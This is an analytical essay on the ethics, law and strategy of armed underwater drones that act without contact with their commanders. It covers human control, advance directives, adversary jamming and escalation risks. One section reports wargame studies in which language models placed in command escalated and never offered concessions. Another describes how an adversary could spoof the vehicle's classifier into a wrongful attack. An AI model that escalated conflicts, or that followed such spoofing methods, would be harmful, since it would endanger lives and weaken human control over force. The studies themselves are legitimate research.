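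Some critics of autonomous weapons, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, say that a human must make a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Roorda argues that careful planning under NATO's existing targeting procedures can be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can control an outcome from far away and long beforehand, but they doubt that commanders currently understand these weapons well enough to meet the tracing condition, whatever the procedures require. A live link does not guarantee control either. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American statement that an operator who presses a button by reflex exercises "little, if any, judgment".

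The strait order comes close to meeting both conditions. An officer can read every branch and understand that the vehicle will not fire without permission. Its behaviour tracks the officer's decision whenever a message gets through. When the link is down, the vehicle does not respond to the moral case for using force to save the ship, but the officer knew and accepted that.

The altered order could satisfy tracing if the officer who signed it understood the software and expected to answer for its mistakes. But it fails tracking on day 22. The officer permitted an attack because a submarine might be about to kill 300 people, and the software could not tell whether this captain meant to fire. If the two governments had settled their dispute on day ten, the vehicle would have behaved the same way even though the officer's reasons had changed.

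Baum and colleagues distinguish reasons close to a particular action from broader ones such as plans, values and professional duties. An order written in advance suits the broader reasons, because a duty to spare neutral ships will probably be the same three weeks later. It suits the closer reasons less well, because whether a particular submarine is dangerous may change in that time.

A well-made order could permit an attack without a live link and meet both conditions, but only in much the same narrow circumstances in which the attack would be lawful. There must be a war, the permission must lapse within hours, and the software must reliably identify enemy submarines. Planners could make identification easier by choosing suitable waters, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists.

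Meeting the conditions would not make an attack right. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can be in meaningful control of it, and is culpable because of that control.

### Advance control directives

Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later cannot speak for themselves. In *Meaningful human command* (2023), the philosopher and cognitive scientist S. Kate Devitt proposes a military equivalent, the advance control directive. It would govern machines that are out of contact or that work too quickly or slowly for a human to follow. Devitt argues that a justified autonomous weapon should have such a directive, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

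The commander would prepare the plan with lawyers, engineers, simulation specialists and people with operational experience. They would run the vehicle through simulated missions, speeding up long, quiet patrols so that its decisions came at a pace that suited the commander. Some wargaming software can already corrupt sensor readings and delay messages, so the commander could see how the plan worked when the communications link was failing.

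The directive would describe the vehicle and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it works, the missions it may carry out and the laws that apply. It would record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, safety procedures, plans for recovering a damaged vehicle and the data to keep for later review. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer is responsible for from the behaviour the commander has authorised. Investigators could learn from it not only what the vehicle was told to do, as they could from a mission order, but also why someone thought that acceptable.

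| Who | Part in the directive |
|---|---|
| Lawyers, engineers and other specialists | Advise the commander and test the plan in simulation |
| Commander of the vehicle | Knows it intimately, prepares the directive and signs it |
| More senior commander | Understands the main decision points and, as a general rule, accepts ultimate responsibility for sending the vehicle |
| State | Sets the training required and ratifies the agreement |

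Devitt wants responsibility to rest with specific people, not with a team as a whole. As with medical consent, a signature on an order should count only if the signer was free to refuse, properly informed and able to understand the decision. A commander who saw only the classifier's best test scores would not be properly informed. The signer would also answer for inaction. If the vehicle held fire and the ship sank, the person who signed the strait order would have to explain why the vehicle did not fire.

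The main objection is that whoever writes the instructions cannot foresee the case in which they will be used. Devitt acknowledges a good deal of evidence that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness changes quickly and real choices differ from the ones patients imagined. The problem could be worse in war, since an enemy may deliberately create situations nobody planned for.

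Devitt replies that engineers can limit a machine to a few functions for which people can plan acceptable behaviour, and that it will not depart from what they authorised. This is a good answer if the vehicle holds fire whenever something unforeseen happens, but it is much weaker for an order that permits attack, because the vehicle first has to recognise that the situation is unforeseen. On day 22, the software could not distinguish the neutral submarine from the threat that the order's author had planned for.

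The medical comparison has other limits. Patients usually have relatives or doctors who can interpret a directive in light of what has happened since, but a vehicle out of contact has only its software. Patients also decide about their own bodies, while a commander authorises the deaths of people who have not consented. Devitt points out that commanders risk legal consequences and moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believe was wrong. Those risks may make commanders more careful, but the people killed still have not consented.

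Baum and colleagues recommend repeatedly revising an agent's limits after reviewing what it did. A navy could do this safely by sending the vehicle on patrols with its torpedo locked and having it log every contact it would have attacked. Officers could then check how many of those contacts were neutral or friendly. In peacetime, however, these patrols would reveal many false alarms but hardly any missed attackers. Baum and colleagues also warn that reviews and documents can create an illusion of control, and they would postpone deployment if people cannot properly inspect and correct a high-risk system.

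### Should a machine decide to kill if it makes fewer mistakes?

Many critics would object even if the software became more accurate than a human crew. They say that a person who decides to kill can recognise the victims as human beings, look for a reason to spare them and feel the seriousness of the decision. Software only checks whether a score has crossed a threshold. In the critics' view, killing people this way violates the victims' dignity, even if they are lawful targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that the Holy See has made a similar argument.

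Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that submarine warfare has never involved much recognition of the victims. A captain who fires a torpedo usually knows them only as a sound or a mark on a display, and a CAPTOR mine could not have considered them at all. A critic can answer that a captain can at least hold back for a reason no one specified in advance. By one account, Savitsky ordered B-59's nuclear torpedo readied, then calmed down, consulted two other officers and surfaced, although rules also limited when he could fire it.

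Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, says that the strongest form of the dignity argument depends on seeing the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only a means of killing, the argument depends on conventions about what is respectful. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that either a responsibility gap or a machine's inability to act for the right reasons makes autonomous weapons wrong in principle.

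A rule against machine killing could lead to more deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that human crews sink the wrong submarine in three of every hundred attacks and vehicles do so in one. Requiring human crews would then cause two more wrongful sinkings per hundred attacks, or about a hundred deaths. Someone who accepts the dignity argument has to say that avoiding machine decisions justifies those deaths. No published evidence suggests that navies face this choice yet, since sonar software cannot reliably infer what a captain intends.

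Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, disagree with each other about parts of this question. They report that some people would consider autonomous weapons mandatory once these weapons outperformed humans at sparing civilians. Others think that an attack cannot comply with the ethics of war unless a human will is present when it happens. They also suggest that a lower error rate may not be a sufficient defence because morality demands perfection in avoiding unnecessary killing, though no human crew meets that standard either.

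The opposing claim is that refusing to act can abandon people who could be saved. In the strait, nobody else may be able to stop the submarine. If the ship had sailed without an escort because the navy had promised to guard it, the navy could not disclaim responsibility for its loss. A duty to protect the ship gives the navy a strong reason to send an escort, maintain a relay and program the vehicle to warn the ship, but it is not evidence that the submarine is hostile. The moral case for lethal force, like the legal one, becomes much stronger once the submarine has fired and may fire again.

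Firing early is also harder to excuse for the vehicle than for a human captain, because the vehicle has no crew to protect. Sparrow and Lucas suggest that it might have to use active sonar, surface or wait for permission to avoid hitting the wrong target, even if this exposed it to attack. Taken to its limit, this reasoning would rule out fully autonomous attacks, but they reply that losing the vehicle could endanger people who depend on it. In the strait, for example, a vehicle destroyed before it sent its warning could not help the ship.

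### Does it matter that the target is a vessel?

The ICRC distinguishes autonomous weapons that target people from those that target military objects, and this distinction seems to favour armed UUVs. The distinction has some moral basis, because software that attacks submarines doesn't have to judge individuals by their appearance or behaviour.

The distinction between targeting a submarine and targeting people makes little difference to the crew. Sparrow and Lucas explain that the ethics of naval war focuses on vessels because their crews act together, and because an attacker can rarely strike some of the people aboard without endangering the rest. This is a reason to treat the crew and the submarine as one target, but not to ignore the crew. If it is wrong for software to decide that fifty people should die, it is still wrong when the software targets the submarine they are in.

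Sparrow and Lucas also argue that the lives of enemy combatants matter ethically even where the law of proportionality doesn't count them. In their example, a commander would be wrong to order an attack on a large number of troops who pose no immediate threat, knowing that an agreed surrender takes effect the next day. A vehicle that had been out of contact for three weeks could sink a submarine in the same circumstances without anyone having considered whether the crew's deaths still served a purpose.

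The objection from dignity would not apply if the contact were another UUV. A navy could permit its vehicle to attack only uncrewed craft, but the software would then have to establish that nobody was aboard, and a large UUV may sound much like a small, quiet submarine.

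## Could an adversary exploit the vehicle's rule, or could a mistaken attack widen a conflict?

An adversary who learns what a UUV does when it cannot reach its commanders can exploit that behavior. If the vehicle holds fire, the adversary can prevent it from attacking by jamming its communications. If it is free to attack, the adversary can jam the link so that nobody can stop a shot, then trick the vehicle into firing at a neutral submarine or one from its own navy.

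### The contest between jammer and vehicle

An adversary might put a small loudspeaker near the route of a neutral submarine and play the sound of torpedo tubes flooding. The vehicle's software would report a hostile submarine about to fire, and the vehicle, getting no answer from its commanders, would launch its torpedo. The torpedo, searching with its own sonar, would get only a weak echo from the loudspeaker and home in on the nearest real hull, the neutral submarine's.

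The table shows the harm to the vehicle's navy under three defaults, counting the loss of the ship as 1. As in the earlier examples, sinking the wrong submarine is ten times as harmful, and a warning prevents half of the harm to the ship but adds 0.05 of its own. The table is simplified by assuming that a shot always stops a real attacker, a staged threat always fools the software, and officers judge correctly when the link works.

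| Adversary's move | Hold on silence | Warn the ship and hold | Fire on silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the link alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jams and attacks the ship | 1 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Jams and stages a false threat | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |

An adversary who knows the vehicle's rule can exploit it whether the vehicle holds fire or attacks. The navy can lose at most the ship if the vehicle holds fire, but an attack can lead to a loss ten times as great.

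In game theory, being unpredictable can help in such contests. If the vehicle randomly fired in response to silence one time in eleven, both of the adversary's tricks would do the same average harm, about 0.91. That is only slightly better than always holding. Warning the ship and holding reduces the worst result to 0.55, and adding the best random chance of firing, one in 21, reduces it only to 0.52. For that small gain, the navy would have to leave to chance whether the vehicle killed a submarine's crew.

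The adversary can also mix its moves. If, when it jams, it attacks ten times out of eleven and stages a false threat the other time, the chance that a contact is a real attacker is 0.91, the threshold at which firing is no better than holding.

The table also assumes that whatever hurts one side helps the other. But an adversary might not want to stage a sinking that could draw it into a war, while a third party might. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), call this catalytic escalation, and give the example of someone hacking one state's weapon to attack another state. They consider it unlikely, but using a jammer and a loudspeaker would take less skill than hacking.

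### Secrecy, limits and extra caution

Keeping the rule secret has some of the same effect as choosing at random, because the adversary has to prepare for either response. But the adversary could test how the vehicle responds by jamming its communications and sending past it a cheap uncrewed craft that sounds like a submarine. It could also capture a vehicle and read the mission order. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that fail-safes such as returning home after losing contact cannot guarantee control, citing an American stealth drone that came down in Iran in 2011.

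Limits on area and targets help even if the adversary knows them. If a vehicle may fire only once, and only inside a small area that neutral submarines rarely enter, an adversary has few chances to stage a false threat and the vehicle can sink at most one vessel by mistake. The adversary could still attack the ship outside that area, so these limits protect neutrals better than they protect the ship.

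Jamming should also make the vehicle more cautious, even though it may be a sign of an attack. Suppose an adversary jams the link 100 times as a contact appears, and 20 of these are real attacks and 80 are harassment. If the software flags 95% of the attacks and 1% of the harassment cases, an alarm is right about 96% of the time, which is above the 0.91 threshold for firing. Now suppose 20 of the 80 harassment cases are staged threats that fool the software 80% of the time. An alarm is then right only 53% of the time. These figures are invented, but any adversary who is present and able to attack is also able to deceive the software.

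If the adversary plans to attack the ship, a vehicle that holds back helps it, so someone else has to respond. Headquarters can treat a missed report as an alarm, radio the ship and send an aircraft. Jamming an acoustic link does not cut the ship's radio, and an underwater jammer is loud enough for others to locate. Signal fading would cause many false alarms, but a message telling the crew to be more alert does little harm.

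### Would a known readiness to fire deter jamming?

A vehicle that always holds fire when it loses contact may encourage adversaries to jam its communications. If they knew that it would attack when jammed, they would have a reason not to jam it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such threats to a game of chicken in which one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that only the other driver can swerve to avoid a crash.

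Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. Their British participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which President Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin makes the final decision to launch, and in the other an AI system launches automatically.

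| Participants | Effect of automation on the perceived chance of nuclear use | Effect on willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Up 12.3 percentage points | Lower |
| About 1,060 members of the public, with milder wording | Higher | No statistically significant change |
| 117 members of Parliament | Up 0.6 points, not significant | Slightly lower |

Automation may therefore make a threat a little more effective, though the politicians, whose views matter most in a crisis, hardly found it more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz also told participants that intelligence agencies had confirmed that the automatic system was on. An adversary facing a UUV would have no such confirmation, because the rule exists only in software. The state that deployed the UUV would give up control without being able to prove it, which *A Stable Nuclear Future?* compares to a driver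 tearing out the steering wheel but being unable to throw it out of the window.

Deterrence also depends on assuring those who comply that they will not be attacked. A UUV cannot provide that assurance because it cannot reliably tell jamming from natural signal fading. A captain who had left the link alone could still be attacked because noisy pumps or a change in the water had disrupted it. If an adversary stopped jamming and apologised, the vehicle might not receive or understand the message.

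In the first experiment, automation also raised the perceived chance of accidental nuclear use by over 13 points. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could make the target more likely to back down, but in the strait it could just as well persuade an adversary to destroy the vehicle before it fired. Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend automating nuclear launches, and Johnson, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, argues that replacing human judgment with AI in strategic decisions would be fundamentally destabilising. A navy that wants to deter jamming could instead announce that its officers will treat jamming as hostile and send ships to find the source, a threat that humans could carry out, adjust or call off.

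### Wargames and language models

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame of a conventional conflict in which the opposing sides used AI and autonomous systems. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse at understanding human signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

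A navy might likewise switch its UUVs from holding fire to firing as a show of determination. But an opponent could not see the change in a submerged vehicle, and the order to switch back might not reach the vehicle. The RAND study was exploratory and drew on one game, so it is better evidence of how such escalation could happen than of how likely it is.

People may also be quick to exploit weak communications. Schwartz and Horowitz describe wargames by Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer in which some groups of officers, officials and academics could use a cyber weakness in an opponent's nuclear command system, and many did. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this advantage launched a nuclear attack.

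*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an experiment in which five language models, placed in command, chose among 27 actions during a simulated 14-day crisis. All of them escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In other tests the paper describes, one model escalated far more than another, so results for one model may not apply to others.

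In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, 12 of which had a deadline. On each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from surrender to full nuclear war. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every game against the other models, and the median of its highest escalation level in each game was 175 on a scale that runs up to 1,000. With a deadline, it won 75% of its games, and the median rose to 900. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

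Payne also programmed accidents, in which the software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe action. The opponent saw the action without knowing that it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war twice, both times because an accident had turned a lesser choice into the most extreme one. Opponents de-escalated in response to only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which included threats. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

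A UUV does not have to run a language model. The one in the strait follows fixed steps, so it would not become more aggressive near a deadline unless someone wrote that into its order. Payne's results are more relevant to what might happen ashore afterwards. The submarine's government would know about the sinking but not the classifier's mistake, and officials on both sides might ask language models for advice. The evidence is limited even for that situation, because the states in Payne's study were fictional and the rules rewarded winning.

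Games also cannot show how often a UUV would misidentify a submarine, because their designers supply the performance figures. For example, Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) added autonomous land vehicles to a commercial tabletop game by changing its rules and combat statistics (*An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*).

A navy could use crisis games to learn more about how people would react to a mistaken attack. In early 2023, CSIS ran such games as a randomised trial, giving players with at least ten years of national security experience different amounts of information about a rival's use of AI. In a similar trial, researchers could tell some teams that a UUV had sunk their submarine by mistake and others that a human captain had, then compare their responses.

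### Submarines with nuclear missiles

The submarine in the strait might carry nuclear missiles. States hide these submarines at sea so they can retaliate even after a surprise attack. A government that lost one during a crisis might fear that the enemy had started to destroy them all, and might consider using its remaining missiles before it lost those too. Even shadowing, normally one of the vehicle's milder options, could look like preparation for an attack.

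*A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that predictions of drones making the ocean "transparent" are probably exaggerated. Small vehicles have short-range sensors and limited batteries, and they need relays that an enemy can jam. They would have to find and attack every missile submarine at nearly the same time to remove the threat of retaliation. These limits make a planned first strike harder, but a single mistaken attack would not require such coordination. A government that wrongly believed its submarines were vulnerable might also put its forces on higher alert or delegate authority to launch.

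The danger depends on where the vehicles patrol. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write that only Chinese and British missile submarines have to pass through narrow waters to bring their main targets within range. But armed UUVs would be most useful to a navy in narrow waters. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026), on the possible role of submarine drones in a war over Taiwan, quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, as wanting to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". The more armed vehicles a navy sends into such waters, the more often one will meet a submarine that its planners did not expect.

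Governments may also misunderstand each other's moves. In the US Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment Amphibious Warfare Simulation* (2014), the Chinese side moved land-based missiles to protect them, and the American side took this as a sign of resolve and sent missile submarines to sea. China then deployed its own missile submarines as a deliberate signal, but the Americans never learned of the deployment. If one of those submarines had disappeared, the two sides would have disagreed about what it had been doing.

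### Not knowing who fired

Identifying an underwater attacker can take weeks. The South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank on 26 March 2010, killing 46 sailors. On 20 May, an international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, but North Korea denied responsibility, and China and Russia did not endorse the finding. Several navies use the Mk 48 torpedo, so fragments of one might not show whose vehicle fired it.

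The vehicle's own government might not know either. If its UUV had been out of contact for a week, officials might honestly deny an attack and later learn they were wrong. The other government would probably conclude that they had lied.

Governments can also be slow to learn of a loss. When the American submarine *Scorpion* sank with 99 men in May 1968, the Navy raised the alarm only after the submarine failed to reach port five days later. In February 2009, British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic, and France at first said its submarine had probably hit a shipping container. Those countries were allies in peacetime, but in a crisis, a government that had lost touch with a missile submarine would have to decide how to respond before it knew whether the cause was an accident, an attack or only a radio failure.

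### Poseidon

Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, is the extreme case because of its warhead and its long journey, during which two governments could agree to stop a war. Lemmer (2022), in *Poseidon*, puts its likely speed at 70 knots and its likely yield at two megatons. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* calculates that at that speed the torpedo would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea.

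Outsiders do not know whether Russia could recall Poseidon. Lemmer describes two possible designs. In one, Poseidon travels straight to a preset city without further contact, so silence would not stop it. In the other, it roams the oceans in regular contact with Russian command until ordered to attack, and would keep waiting if it heard nothing. There have also been rumours of a version that waits on the seabed for a launch order.

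Lenta.ru's *Атомная подлодка «Хабаровск»* (2026), a Russian news report, described a Poseidon strike as impossible to cancel, but this is weak evidence of how its command system works. A recall link would reduce the danger, though it could fail underwater, and an enemy would have a strong incentive to forge the recall message.

In 2019, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own targets. If it goes to a preset city, a human decides to kill before launch, and the problem is that nobody may be able to reverse that decision. Russian officials have also described Poseidon as a weapon against groups of warships. Lemmer notes that in this role it would need either contact with command or the ability to track the ships itself, and that either could reveal it. If it tracked the ships itself, it would be more like the vehicle in the strait, but it would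 carry a nuclear warhead.

Russia is still preparing to field Poseidon. Nilsen (2026), in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time*, reported in August that the *Khabarovsk*, a submarine built to carry the weapon, was on trials in the White Sea. Lemmer expects the submarine to carry six of them.

### Hotlines, zones and rules for encounters

Governments could use a hotline to explain what a vehicle has done, even though the hotline cannot reach the vehicle. A navy that lost contact with an armed UUV could tell the other side roughly where its orders confine it and when its permission to fire expires. This would reveal part of the patrol plan, but may be worth doing in a crisis. To prevent false denials, engineers could make the vehicle release a buoy that reports any torpedo launch. The hotline must also keep working during the crisis. *The United States' Nuclear Command,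 Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) mentions CATALINK, an Institute for Security and Technology initiative on secure and reliable nuclear crisis communications.

Rivals could agree to keep armed UUVs out of zones where each other's missile submarines patrol. A vehicle can obey this restriction even when it cannot contact its commanders. The zones would have to be large enough not to reveal the submarines' locations. They would not protect a submarine that had to leave its zone through a strait, and a vehicle with a navigation fault could enter a zone by mistake.

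Navies already have rules for encounters at sea. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their ships and aircraft would not simulate attacks on each other, and in 2014 Pacific navies adopted a voluntary code for unplanned encounters. Both mainly cover crews who can see or radio one another. New rules could require UUVs to keep a minimum distance from crewed submarines, forbid them from following missile submarines, and ban jamming near armed vehicles in peacetime. The "joint guardrails" that President Trump spoke of after meeting President Xi could include such rules.

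A shared sound signal would help too. In 2017, NATO adopted JANUS, an openly published standard for simple digital messages underwater. With a similar standard, a UUV could announce that it has no crew, or a submarine could tell the UUV to keep away. An attacker could misuse a "do not fire" signal to get closer to the ship. In peacetime, that would gain the attacker little if the vehicle already held fire by default, and the signal would give the vehicle another contact to report.
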